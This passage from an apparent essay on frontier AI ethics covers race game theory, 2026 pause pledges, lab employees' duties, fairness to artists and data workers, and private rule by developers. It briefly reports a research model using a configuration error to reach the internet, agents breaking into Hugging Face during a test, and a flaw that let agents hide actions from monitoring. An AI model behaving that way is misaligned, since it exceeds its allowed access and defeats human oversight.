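If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. So A should race whatever B does, and the same goes for B. They end up with 1 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had held back.

Now suppose that each company would rather hold back as long as the other does.

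| Assurance game | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A still does better by racing if B races, so two companies that distrust each other can get stuck racing. But neither has a reason to race if it trusts the other to hold back. With these numbers, A should hold back if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same.

The difference affects what a company ought to promise. In the prisoner's dilemma, "I will hold back if you do" is not believable, because A would want to race even if B held back. The companies need someone to change the payoffs, and a penalty of 2 for racing would be enough to make holding back the better choice whatever the other company did. In the assurance game, the same promise commits A only to what it would want to do anyway, and it gives B a reason to hold back. When a promise requires so little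 of a company and might prevent a catastrophe, it is hard to see what could justify refusing.

Leaders who say their technology might kill everyone can hardly claim to be in a prisoner's dilemma. Winning a race is worth little if it is likely to kill the winner, so they should prefer that everyone hold back. They might still disagree about how likely that is, or want to win badly enough to take the chance, but then the obstacle is their own preference and they should not blame the competition.

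Carlsmith says that some companies, including some that might join the race, seem determined to go ahead whatever anyone else does. He thinks this defeats the argument that Anthropic should simply act as it wants everyone to act. A promise to stop if *every* rival stops may also be worthless for this reason. *Same Song, New Ticker*, in the newsletter Tech Trenches, says one such pledge by Anthropic "never has to be kept", since one rival will always refuse. A serious promise would have to specify which rivals need to stop and what would count as evidence that they had.

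Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny may also deter companies from cooperating on safety, even when cooperation would plainly do good. An agreement between competitors to stop making a product is close to what antitrust law exists to prevent. A company can still state publicly, on its own, what it would do if others slowed down, and it can ask the government for permission to do more.

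### Promises and pauses in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the February 2026 version, Anthropic would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. There is a case for dropping a promise to stop alone if competitors would carry on anyway. But the condition should then depend on what competitors do, rather than on Anthropic's lead. Two equally advanced companies with this policy would both keep going, even if each would prefer that both stopped.

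In a later, better-structured pledge quoted by Lawfare, a leading developer said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if others at or near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". An assurance game requires this kind of promise, although the word "expect" leaves the developer room to back out.

In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the American government to help build the tools needed to slow development if that ever became necessary. Signing commits nobody to slowing down, but the request is right because companies cannot trust each other to show restraint without a way to check.

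OpenAI then showed that a developer can pause some training without waiting for its rivals. It did so after the break-in at Hugging Face, and again in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company tightened its security and resumed training on 1 October, which it announced three weeks later. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its live safeguards, but they had not verified this.

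These pauses count against the strongest form of the replaceability argument, since OpenAI stopped and did not lose its place at the frontier. But they were short, and OpenAI was repairing its own security. A company might keep its place after a short pause like that and still lose it by waiting a year.

Amodei proposed three steps in his September essay. The first was to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Anthropic committed to it immediately. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, which he said would need government help. The third was to seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Starting with evaluators makes sense because they could tell each company whether the others were keeping their word. OpenAI made the same commitment as Anthropic, but by December Zvi Mowshowitz judged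 that neither company was giving evaluators the full access it had promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

On 29 September the main American developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, at a meeting on 3 December to carry it out, they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to aim for a board committee to review compliance by the end of January. These are useful checks on each company, but none requires anyone to slow down.

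The clearest act of restraint since October is Anthropic's decision to postpone the first stage of training its next model from November to January. It will wait longer if its security and safety work is not ready by then (Mynavi News, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026), and it is moving more than a hundred additional technical staff to that work. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make the next one more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a similar wait of 60 to 90 days from all frontier developers. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes him as saying that no security incident prompted the delay.

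Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see training begin. The company had mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing on 19 November. The newsletter accepts that the schedule did change, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. But a rival that wanted to match the delay could not verify it, and in the assurance game a pause that others cannot see does little good, even if it is sincere.

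What Amodei wants also matters. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might develop the technology first. Zvi Mowshowitz would like him to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if it bound every relevant party. Amodei's answer would show whether he objects to any pause or only to a unilateral one. If he would welcome a pause that included everyone, other companies would have more reason to seek one. If not, he cannot defend Anthropic's work by replaceability alone and must argue that building superintelligence is worth the risk in itself. Carlsmith denies that it is.

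So far governments have not changed developers' incentives. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports no new laws in the eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, dismissed the plan in Amodei's second essay as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones cannot. The worry is reasonable, since companies that agree to slow down have an interest in keeping newcomers out. But Amodei's proposals are aimed at companies at or near the frontier, which limits the harm to smaller ones.

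There is also some doubt about how much power to stop training Anthropic wants the government to have. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin describes a draft federal bill that he says Anthropic had been quietly circulating. Under the draft he describes, the government could halt training only by persuading a court that the danger was imminent and that nothing milder would work, and the order would lapse after 45 days. That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's public call for regulators who can block a dangerous training run. A company that says it would stop if the law stopped everyone has a duty not to make that law ineffective.

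Even so, the replaceability argument has become harder to use. In 2025 a developer could say that its rivals would never slow down, but in 2026 the heads of several leading companies said publicly that the industry should. Each of these companies therefore owes the others a definite offer to slow down.

### Working for a developer

Most people who work on frontier models cannot make such an offer on their company's behalf. *Excuses, excuses* (2025) argues that the industry treats them as central to its business but marginal as moral agents, which lets them build "thinking machines" without thinking about their own responsibilities. The article draws on studies that asked developers about their work. Many felt responsible for more than their job descriptions covered, but they had no strong professional community to examine their choices, and their workplaces often discouraged them from acting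 on their views.

The article draws on Arthur Applbaum, who wrote about people whose professional roles seem to permit what would otherwise be wrong. One of his examples is Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, who served the king and then the revolutionaries who had the king beheaded. Sanson could say that he was a professional and that judging the sentences was not his job. Applbaum argues that lawyers defend themselves in much the same way, and that a killing or a deception is still one when it is given a professional name. Similarly, an engineer who makes a dangerous model more powerful is still doing so when she describes her work as only improving test scores.

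Competition excuses an AI developer even less than it excuses a lawyer. Two lawyers can each argue one side because a judge hears both and rules limit what they may do, but companies racing to build superintelligence have no judge.

Employees also receive much of their pay in shares, so someone who helps decide whether a model is safe to release may lose a lot of money by saying no. Carlsmith acknowledged this conflict but decided to accept shares for now. He mentioned what he could donate, as well as his freedom, security and family. One colleague said that the value of his own shares had almost no effect on his judgement. When others replied that people rarely notice everything that sways them, the colleague answered that his friends and his status at work probably biased him more than his shares did.

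That may be true, but a company could pay the people who assess risk in cash instead of shares. Paying them less than the shares were worth would be a mistake, because good researchers would then have a reason to choose other work. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #195* that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over what he saw as the industry's disregard for risk, has pledged to donate his equity. Giving shares away removes the personal gain, though a donor who still holds them may want her charity to get a good price.

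Working for an AI developer can also limit what a person says publicly. Carlsmith agreed to get Anthropic's approval for anything he writes about his work there but kept the right to publish on other subjects. He said he would consider being unable to write as he wanted a strong reason to leave. He published his doubts about the company partly so that nobody would mistake his joining for an endorsement.

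Wiblin argues that staff who object, and sometimes resign and speak out, have achieved a surprising amount, because companies are afraid of losing people they need. This weakens the replaceability argument for individuals. George's employer could fill his post easily, but the best AI researchers are scarce. Replacing a researcher who resigns also does not undo what she has told the public. The Business Times notes that Amodei's September essay followed Coxon's resignation, though the timing does not prove that the resignation prompted the essay.

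A person can resign in protest from a given company only once, which is a reason to wait until it will matter but also an easy excuse for never doing it. According to the Axios article, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and some want to stop training new ones. People in that position should decide in advance what would make them leave, and tell someone they trust, because otherwise each new danger will seem only slightly worse than the last one they accepted.

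### Philosophers on the payroll

Carlsmith is one of several philosophers whom developers now employ. The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* mentions Amanda Askell at Anthropic and Iason Gabriel and Henry Shevlin at Google DeepMind. They help decide, for example, when a model should follow strict rules and when it should weigh harms against benefits. Critics quoted in the article call such hiring "ethics-washing" because it makes a company look thoughtful while the philosophers remain accountable to its investors.

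Oisín Keohane, a philosopher at the University of Dundee, defends working with the companies. He told The Irish Times that developers will make moral choices anyway, and that refusing to take part only makes those choices "less examined". This is also a replaceability argument, but it is stronger than the companies' own because a philosopher can improve a model's behaviour without making it more dangerous. Keohane concedes that OpenAI gave sceptics their best evidence yet when it did not replace its departing head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar. OpenAI says ethical considerations are deeply embedded in its work.

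The questions a company lets its philosophers answer determine what they can improve. Most of the work described in public concerns how a model should behave, and Carlsmith admits that the greatest danger may lie elsewhere. Well-written instructions will not make a model safe if it doesn't follow them, and other people usually decide whether to train and release it. A philosopher who can read the risk assessments, put a dissent before the board and publish it after leaving may change those decisions. One who can only refine the model's behavior may do honest and useful work, but the company should not cite her presence as a reason to trust its decision to build the model.

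## How the gains, the costs and the power should be shared

A developer can be right to build a model and still treat people unfairly. It may take their work without asking, keep most of the profit, or leave strangers to bear the burdens. These are questions of distributive justice, the part of ethics about who should get what.

### Artists and writers

Many artists say that AI developers have stolen from them. Goetze (2024), in *AI Art is Theft*, asks what kind of theft this could be, since the developers took no physical artworks. Image generators occasionally reproduce a training picture almost exactly, but too rarely for plagiarism to be the main complaint. They can also imitate a living artist's style. Soon after the image generator Stable Diffusion came out, users discovered that adding the name of the Polish artist Greg Rutkowski to a request produced better fantasy scenes, and he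 says interest in his commissioned work has dropped. But human beginners also imitate artists they admire, so imitation alone may not be theft.

Goetze concludes that the central complaint is theft of labour. One protester compared developers to people who send robots to harvest a farmer's wheat and hand it to bakers. Goetze supports the complaint with John Locke's argument that you own yourself, so you own your labour and what you make with it from materials you were free to use. An artist owns her pictures because she makes them from ideas and techniques that belong to nobody. On this view, a developer that trains a model on those pictures without permission can't rightly claim to own the model, just as someone who bakes a cake with stolen grain can't rightly claim to own the cake.

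Goetze answers the objection that if training a model on artists' pictures without asking is theft, studying them in art school seems to be theft too. Theft is wrong, Goetze argues, because it disrespects the owner's wishes, and what an owner has agreed to depends on shared expectations. Artists who post their work online accept that other people will learn from it, but until recently most had no idea that companies were collecting it to train models. Similarly, people who shared personal details with friends on Facebook had not agreed to let advertisers use those details. The interviews with queer artists in *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026) fit this account. Several artists called training without consent theft, and how they judged a use of their work depended partly on what they had expected.

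An artist who posts her work online has agreed to let companies collect it only if she had a real chance to refuse. A developer might claim that artists who still post have accepted the practice, since most of them now know about it. But knowing about it doesn't amount to agreeing, just as someone who expects burglars hasn't invited them in.

Goetze also points to scale. A human artist studies a limited number of works and paints slowly, while a model trained on billions of pictures can produce new ones almost at once. The profits go to rich companies, and some of the worst losses fall on people such as low-paid animators in East Asia. The complaint is serious, but it does not seem to be about theft. Power looms ruined hand weavers without taking anything from them, and a model trained only on pictures its developer had paid for could put just as many artists out of work. Goetze accepts that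 royalties would not fix this injustice. Artists therefore have a claim to be asked, and perhaps paid, when a company uses their work, and a separate claim, shared with translators and clerks, to get help when a technology destroys their livelihood.

James McIntyre argues for restrictions on AI training that would not also apply to human learners. *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training* (Bozenhard, 2026) explains two of his arguments. The first is that creators have a strong right over their work, similar to a patent. Human learners may override this right because they have a right to freedom of thought, which models do not have. McIntyre doubts that creators have such a strong right, so he prefers the second argument, that the owner of a website may admit readers but keep out programs that collect training data, just as a gallery may let visitors look at its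 paintings but forbid photography.

Bozenhard objects that this protects website owners, and most artists have little power to bargain with them. Meta, for example, trains its models on public Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007, and many artists would lose too much by leaving those sites. We can praise or blame a human artist for how she uses other people's work, or ask for her reasons. Bozenhard calls this inspirational responsibility and argues that creative life depends on it. Since a model cannot bear this responsibility, he thinks we may restrict training without restricting human learning. But a developer can give reasons for its choice of data, so someone is answerable for what the model learns. Bozenhard replies that responsibility might then be spread too widely. That would make it harder to decide whom to question, but it would not show that training is wrong. He also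 leaves open what property right would follow from his view.

Copyright may be the wrong remedy even if the artists are right. Geddes (2026), in *The New Art Forgers*, reports that the United States Copyright Office suggested in May 2025 that training might infringe copyright if a model's output dilutes the market for similar works, even if the output does not closely resemble any of them. A federal judge argued similarly a month later. Taken broadly, this view would protect artists from competition as well as copying. *ARTificial* (2024) argues that copyright law is badly suited to the problem, and Silk (2025) thinks we can support paying or protecting artists without stretching copyright so far that it stifles other art. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* proposes a separate right covering the use of works in training. Other scholars prefer a levy on developers, or a compulsory licence,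 which lets developers use a work without permission for a set fee.

Any payment for training might be small. One widely used dataset, LAION-5B, contains nearly 5 billion pictures with captions. If a developer divided $500 million among the people who made them, each picture would earn about ten cents, and an artist with 1,000 pictures in the set would get $100. That would acknowledge her claim to payment but hardly make up for lost commissions.

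### Data workers

Developers pay the people who label training data and judge models' answers, usually through contractors. Critics say developers exploit these workers, and Buddeberg compares their working conditions to those in sweatshops.

Marx argued that employers profit by exploiting workers, paying them less than the full value of their labour. This would make every profitable company an exploiter, so it does not identify anything especially wrong with AI developers. A more useful, narrower account holds that you exploit someone if you take unfair advantage of their weak position, even if they agree to the deal and gain from it.

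Suppose a labeller earns $2 an hour in a town where the only other job pays $1. Her employer can say that it has doubled her income, while nobody criticises a company that never came to the town and did nothing for her. How can it be worse to help her a little than not at all? One answer is that a company may be free to stay away but must deal fairly with the people it does hire. Similarly, a boatman who demands your house in return for saving you from drowning wrongs you, even though he leaves you better off.

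The employer might also warn that the labeller would lose her job if wages rose. This is a real danger, because developers can already replace some human judges with a second model. But a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a frontier system would have to show that it cannot afford to pay labellers a decent wage. It also cannot blame a contractor for setting low wages, since it can write minimum pay and maximum hours into the contract.

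### Rawls and the worst-off

Treating artists and data workers fairly would not settle who should get the rest of the gains. Gabriel (2022) applies John Rawls's theory of justice to this question in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*. Rawls asked what rules people would choose for their society if they did not know their own position in it. He thought they would choose equal basic liberties, fair equality of opportunity, and the difference principle, which allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off as much as possible.

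Rawls applied these principles to the basic structure of society, meaning the main institutions that determine people's rights and prospects, such as the constitution and the economy. Gabriel argues that AI is now part of this structure. Courts, welfare offices and banks use it to help decide who gets bail, benefits and loans. Such decisions profoundly affect people's lives. They also affect whether people remain equal enough to bargain freely with each other. Even a long series of individually fair bargains can leave some people so poor that they must accept whatever the rich offer.

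Gabriel therefore argues that private goals such as profit are not enough to justify using AI in these institutions. Developers and deployers must test their systems beforehand and explain in plain language how well the systems work, so that the public can debate their use. A system that makes the worst-off even worse off is unjust, however efficient it is. The difference principle, fully applied, is stricter and requires the system to do more for the worst-off than any alternative design would.

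Gabriel is less sure how far these principles extend to AI outside the main institutions. This matters for a frontier developer, because one customer may use its model to write birthday poems and another to assess claims for disability benefit. The strict standard makes most sense for assessing claims. The customer would then have the main duty to meet it, but could do so only if the developer disclosed how the model performs.

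### Two policies compared

Imagine a society with three groups of equal size and two policies for developing AI. The numbers measure how well off each group is.

| | Before AI | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-off group | 50 | 150 | 90 |
| Middle group | 20 | 15 | 30 |
| Worst-off group | 5 | 5 | 12 |
| **Total** | **75** | **170** | **132** |

Someone who cares only about the total will choose A, because its total is 38 higher than B's. The difference principle favours B, because the worst-off group gets 12 under B and 5 under A. A sufficiency view, which holds that it matters most that everyone has enough, also favours B if enough means 10, since A leaves the worst-off group below that level. Policy A also makes the middle group worse off than before, so its members would lose while other people gain.

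The difference principle and the sufficiency view can lead to different choices. Suppose a third policy gave the groups 110, 40 and 10. Everyone would have enough, so a sufficiency view could allow us to choose it over B for its higher total of 160. Under the difference principle, we would still choose B because its worst-off group would get 12 instead of 10.

A defender of A will suggest growing the economy first and sharing the proceeds afterwards. Moving 22 points from the best-off group would raise the other two to 30 and 12, the same as under B, and leave the best-off with 128. Even if nearly two-thirds of every transfer were wasted, the best-off could raise the others to those levels and still have 90. On these numbers, A with transfers is better than B for the best-off and no worse for the others.

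But a group that has just tripled its wealth may have enough influence to prevent the transfers. Gabriel adds that money cannot replace everything people lose. Rawls counted the social basis of self-respect among the goods that institutions distribute, and a payment may do little for someone who has lost a respected place in society. Gabriel therefore wants developers to consider inequality when they design systems, while they can still prevent some of it.

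The numbers also don't show where people live. Rawls meant the difference principle to apply within a single society, so if the worst-off people are data workers abroad, his theory does not require an American policy to benefit them as much as possible. Some of his followers apply the principle to the whole world, which seems reasonable for a technology that affects people everywhere.

### The libertarian reply

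On Robert Nozick's entitlement theory, whether a distribution is just depends on how people got what they have, which a table like this one doesn't show. Suppose a million basketball fans each gladly pay a quarter to watch Wilt Chamberlain play. He ends up much richer than they are, but they have no complaint, since they chose to give him the money. A developer could say the same about its subscribers. On this view, if people in the middle group lose under A merely because their customers moved to a cheaper competitor, their loss does not make the policy unjust, because nobody has a right to customers.

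In *AI and the Social Contract*, Chung and Schiff (2025) grant that Nozick gives a clear test for coercion, but they think his theory overlooks harms that do not come from any agreement. Data brokers, for example, can build detailed profiles of people who have never dealt with them.

A further difficulty is that the theory entitles people to their wealth only if they acquired it justly. If Goetze is right about training data, a libertarian should therefore want developers to compensate artists. Nozick did doubt Locke's idea that you come to own a thing by mixing your labour with it. He asked whether someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea comes to own the sea or just wastes the juice. But a developer cannot use this doubt against artists and then claim to own its model because of the work it put in. It would need some other basis for its own entitlement, and would have to explain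 why artists lack one.

### Sharing a windfall

A windfall clause is a promise by a company to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous. The company makes it early, when such profits seem unlikely and the promise costs little. Nozick could not object, since the promise is voluntary. But the clause may take effect too late. If the threshold were 1 per cent of the world's economic output, which is more than $1 trillion a year, no developer would have owed anything in 2026. People could lose their jobs to AI long before any company became that profitable.

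A public wealth fund could start sooner. The state would own shares in AI companies, or in the whole stock market, and pay the returns to citizens or spend them on services. Citizens would gain as the companies grew, even if no company made a trillion dollars. But a government that depends on developers' profits may be reluctant to restrain them, so a fund spread across the stock market would be safer than one with a large stake in a single AI company.

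Neither idea was part of the accord that developers signed at the White House in September 2026. A promise to share profits would be easier to keep than a promise to slow down, because it takes effect only after a company has succeeded.

### Who bears the costs

Shareholders gain if a model succeeds and can lose only what they invested. People who never owned a share may lose their jobs. They can use a free chatbot as a patient tutor, but that is unlikely to make up for a lost career.

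The clearest signs of harm to workers so far concern the young. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. They did not find that AI was displacing workers in general.

One explanation is that models are good at the routine tasks that companies used to give beginners. But companies might also be hiring fewer beginners because borrowing is expensive, or because technology firms hired too many people during the pandemic. If overhiring by technology firms were the main cause, we should expect a much smaller gap in exposed jobs elsewhere, such as customer service at an insurance company. High interest rates are harder to rule out. They should affect experienced staff too, but a company short of money often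 stops hiring before it dismisses anyone, which affects young workers first.

A young person who cannot find a first job needs help whatever the reason, but the reason affects who should pay for that help. If AI is the cause, there is a case for charging the companies that profit from it, on the principle that those who benefit from a technology should do more about its harms. If the cause is interest rates, AI developers owe her no more than other taxpayers do.

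### Present harms and extinction

Some philosophers think the debate about human extinction has drawn attention away from injustices like these. In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) compare that debate to a Buddhist story in which a fruit falls on a hare's head and the hare, thinking the earth is ending, starts a stampede.

Jecker and colleagues point out that many of the loudest warnings about extinction come from technology leaders, who have a conflict of interest when they lead a debate about the ethics of their own products. They also criticise longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority. William MacAskill, one of its main defenders, concedes that it favours moving resources away from present problems such as global poverty. Jecker and colleagues add that longtermism's best-known supporters are not diverse enough to speak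 for all humanity. They still want society to weigh the risk of extinction, but alongside other urgent problems, and to ensure that disadvantaged groups are not left behind as AI spreads.

The criticism of longtermism does not apply to everyone who worries about extinction. Jecker and colleagues argue that if AI ended humanity, the people who therefore never existed would not be wronged. Even if that is true, the eight billion people killed would be wronged, and Häggström's argument depends only on them. Many people alive today are poor and have no influence over AI companies, so the risk of extinction is also a burden on people who may gain little from AI.

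The conflict of interest is real but does not show that the warnings are false. A company may want investors to think its products are immensely powerful, but it also has reason to persuade regulators that they are safe. We should check both claims.

Whether concern about present injustice and concern about catastrophe crowd each other out depends on what people do about them. Independent access to models would help researchers who look for racial bias as well as those who look for dangerous abilities. But lawmakers have limited time, and a bill that covers only disasters killing thousands will not help someone wrongly denied benefits by a faulty program. Lazar sees some merit in both camps but thinks they overlook the social changes in between, such as AI companions that create new kinds of relationship. He thinks the prospect of AI agents carrying out cyberattacks on their own supports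 those who fear catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face has since made that prospect real, and both camps had reason to want it prevented.

### Private rule

Even if a developer gave everyone what they would get under policy B, people might still object that it alone decides what its model will help them with and whom to cut off. Using power well does not give a developer legitimacy, which is the moral standing to exercise power over others. Similarly, a stranger who took over your household budget might manage it better than you do, but he would have no right to control it.

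Lazar argues that a developer governs a model's users when it steers the model's behaviour. If the model refuses to discuss a medicine with a patient, for example, the company has in effect made a rule about what she may learn from it. He thinks such power is illegitimate, at least on the face of it, if it depends on trade-offs inside the model that nobody can inspect or directly control. The patient is then subject to a rule that the company may not have deliberately chosen.

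The social contract tradition offers several tests of legitimacy, which Chung and Schiff apply mainly to the use of AI in government. Locke required rulers to govern by settled, published laws and to protect people's rights. A developer could partly meet this standard by publishing its model's rules and announcing changes in advance. Rousseau held that people should make the laws they live under, which is a much harder test for a company to meet. Rawls asked what people would agree to under fair conditions, and they would be unlikely to let a company change the rules whenever it liked.

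Nozick's test is the easiest for a developer to pass, because its users accepted the terms of service and can leave. But a model also affects many people who don't use it and never accepted any terms. Chung and Schiff mention, for example, immigration systems that refused people entry based on obscure risk scores, without giving them a proper chance to object. Even users gain little from being free to leave if the few other developers have similar rules.

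A developer may object that every business makes rules, as a newspaper does when it chooses which letters to print without asking the public. A society in which every private project needed public approval would not be free. Gabriel answers this objection by arguing that freedom also requires protection from powerful technologies that other people impose on us. The best way to reconcile the two is to demand more justification as a company's power grows. A new company with a thousand users can reasonably run its chatbot as it likes, but a developer shouldn't have that freedom when its model helps decide who gets a job or a loan.

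Giving the power to governments would not necessarily be better. A state that wrote the rules for every model could have more control over what its citizens read than any one company has. It would be safer to divide the power between competing developers, courts that hear appeals, and legislatures that set limits for all developers. But this would still leave out people abroad. Chung and Schiff note that AI reaches across the world while a government's authority stops at its borders. A US law might make a developer's power over Americans more legitimate, but users in Ghana can't vote for the legislators who pass it.

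This objection to private rule would apply even if the models were perfectly safe, so it is separate from the argument that developers need democratic consent before imposing a risk of catastrophe.

### What developers owe and what states owe

States should do most of the redistribution. Only a state can tax every developer, so that a generous company does not lose out to a selfish one. A company that chose for itself who deserved help would also gain even more power over people's lives. States should decide what rights creators have over training data, support people who lose their work, and limit what private companies may decide.

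Developers have duties that arise from their own conduct, which they can fulfil without waiting for a law. They should seek permission for the work they train on, or at least pay for it, and insist on decent conditions for data workers. They should publish the rules their models follow and give people a way to challenge decisions. Gabriel adds a duty to support just institutions and not to undermine them. This duty would forbid a developer from telling the public that taxes will spread the benefits of AI while lobbying against those taxes to protect its profits.

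This division of labour assumes that states do their part. If they don't, a developer cannot defend policy A by pointing to transfers that nobody is making. It can bind itself to a windfall clause and let independent trustees choose who gets the money, so that giving it away does not add to the developer's power. It can also campaign for a tax that its rivals would also pay. Its own duties matter most to people whom no government is likely to compensate. A data worker in East Africa gets nothing from a wealth fund that pays only Americans, so a fair contract may be her only share of the gains.

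## Whether frontier AI ethics differs in kind from the ethics of earlier technologies

Most accounts of what frontier developers owe rely on old comparisons, such as those with lorry drivers, trustees and surgeons. Some philosophers expect these comparisons to fail because they think frontier AI raises moral problems that no earlier technology raised. Philosophers had a similar dispute about computers in the 1980s and 1990s.

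### The dispute about computers

The philosopher James Moor argued in *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985) that computers give people new choices and often leave a policy vacuum, where rules for making those choices are missing or seem inadequate. People usually cannot fill the vacuum just by applying an ethical theory, because they are also unsure what they are dealing with. Lawmakers who want to stop people copying computer programs, for example, must first decide what a program is. Copyright suits it if it is the expression of an idea, a patent suits it if it is a process, and perhaps nobody can own it if it is only an algorithm. Stealing an office computer raises no such question, because people already understand what theft is.

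Moor traced these problems to what he called logical malleability. A computer can do anything that people can describe as inputs, outputs and logical steps, so he expected computers to spread into every institution and change the questions people ask about those institutions. In the 1984 presidential election, American television networks used computers to project the winner while people in more than half the states were still voting. After asking how well computers count votes, people now had to ask whether an election is fair if some voters learn the projected winner before they vote.

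Walter Maner (1996), in *Is Computer Ethics Unique?*, went further and claimed that some moral problems would not exist at all without computers. He counted a problem as unique if he could find no other machine that raises the same problem and about which we already have a moral judgement that we can easily apply to the computer case. In September 1989, for example, the computer system of a hospital in Washington collapsed because its calendar had counted 32,768 days since the start of 1900, one more than it could store. A car's odometer also returns to zero at its limit, but the engine and brakes keep working, so Maner thought the comparison failed. He also described a programmer who steals $6,000 a year by taking half a cent a month from each of 100,000 bank accounts, so that nobody loses an amount they would miss.

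Maner compared computers only with other machines, which made it too easy to conclude that the ethical problems they raise are unique. His bank thief uses a computer to steal a tiny sum from each of many accounts, but Glover's bandits do much the same without any machine when each takes one bean from each of a hundred villagers.

Deborah Johnson (2001), in *Sorting Out the Uniqueness of Computer-Ethical Issues*, took a middle view, calling the problems new species of traditional moral issues that required no new ethical theory. They concern familiar matters such as privacy, property and harm, but some new feature makes the familiar rules hard to apply. How private an email should be, for instance, depends on whether we think of it as a postcard, a letter or a phone call. Johnson did not think such questions always had a right answer to discover. When lawmakers applied copyright to software,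 they were partly deciding what software would be. She also warned that anyone who copies old arrangements onto a new technology assumes that the old ones were ideal.

### A test for a difference in kind

Maner's abstract for *Is Computer Ethics Unique?* says that some issues are unique because they "inherit the unique properties of the technology". Herman Tavani, another philosopher of computing, objected that this does not follow, because a technology may have a unique feature without raising a unique moral problem. The first printed libel, for example, reached more people than gossip could, but it was not a new kind of wrong.

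Himma (2007), in *Foundational issues in information ethics*, distinguishes four things people might mean when they call computer ethics unique:

- Some acts involving computers do not fit any of the usual moral categories, such as obligatory or permissible. Himma sees little reason to believe this.
- Existing ethical theories cannot settle some problems about computers, even for a perfectly intelligent observer.
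- Existing theories may be able to settle them, but we lack the analogies that would show us how. Himma attributes this view to Maner.
- Computers have a morally important property that no other non-living artefact has. Moral standing would be an example.

Only the claim about existing theories would show that developers need new moral principles. We can test this by asking whether, if we knew all the relevant facts about a frontier model, the principles we already accept would be enough to determine what its developer should do. If so, we may need research or better laws, but not a new principle.

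The test is too easy to pass if we allow vague principles. "Do no unjustified harm" applies to every case but is too general to settle almost any of them, so we should count only principles that give real guidance.

A rule may also stop working because it depends on a fact that is no longer true. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, imagine a "super-persuader", an AI that could talk almost anyone into almost any deal. Consent makes many deals acceptable today, but it would justify very little if people could not resist being persuaded. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn suggest that consent might then count only if the person had a qualified AI adviser. The revised rule would still serve its original purpose of protecting people from exploitation. Many claims that AI needs a new ethics concern rules of this kind.

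### The case for continuity

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the best-known defence of the view that AI is continuous with earlier technologies in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and accept that it may transform society. But they expect this to take decades, because people have to turn new methods into products and then reorganise their work around them. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the view of AI as something like a separate species that may escape human control. They would make society resilient to accidents and misuse rather than put a few institutions in charge of the technology.

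On this view, developers can learn most of their obligations from engineering, product safety and labour law. The employment figures for 2026 give this view some support, since researchers found a gap among young workers in jobs exposed to AI but no widespread displacement.

Seth Lazar (2025), in *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, replies that AI may spread faster than earlier technologies did. Companies that conduct or fund frontier research already own or control much of the software everyone else uses, so a new model can reach billions of people through an update. Lazar accepts that some uses will spread slowly. Both sides could be right, because an email service can switch models overnight, while a hospital takes years to adopt one.

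Slow adoption also does not protect against a model that does damage before anyone buys it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test inside OpenAI. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that better containment is an ordinary engineering task. That is true, but the case for continuity then depends on developers doing that task well.

### The case for a break

The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, that modern technology had changed the nature of human action. Earlier ethics dealt mainly with people who lived at the same time and fairly close together. It took the natural world and the survival of humanity for granted, because people had little power to threaten either. Technology now lets people damage the whole biosphere and harm future generations, who cannot object. Jonas proposed a new imperative, to act so that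 the effects of your action are compatible with the permanence of genuine human life. He also held that when so much is at stake we should give more weight to predictions of disaster than to hopeful ones, a view close to the precautionary principle.

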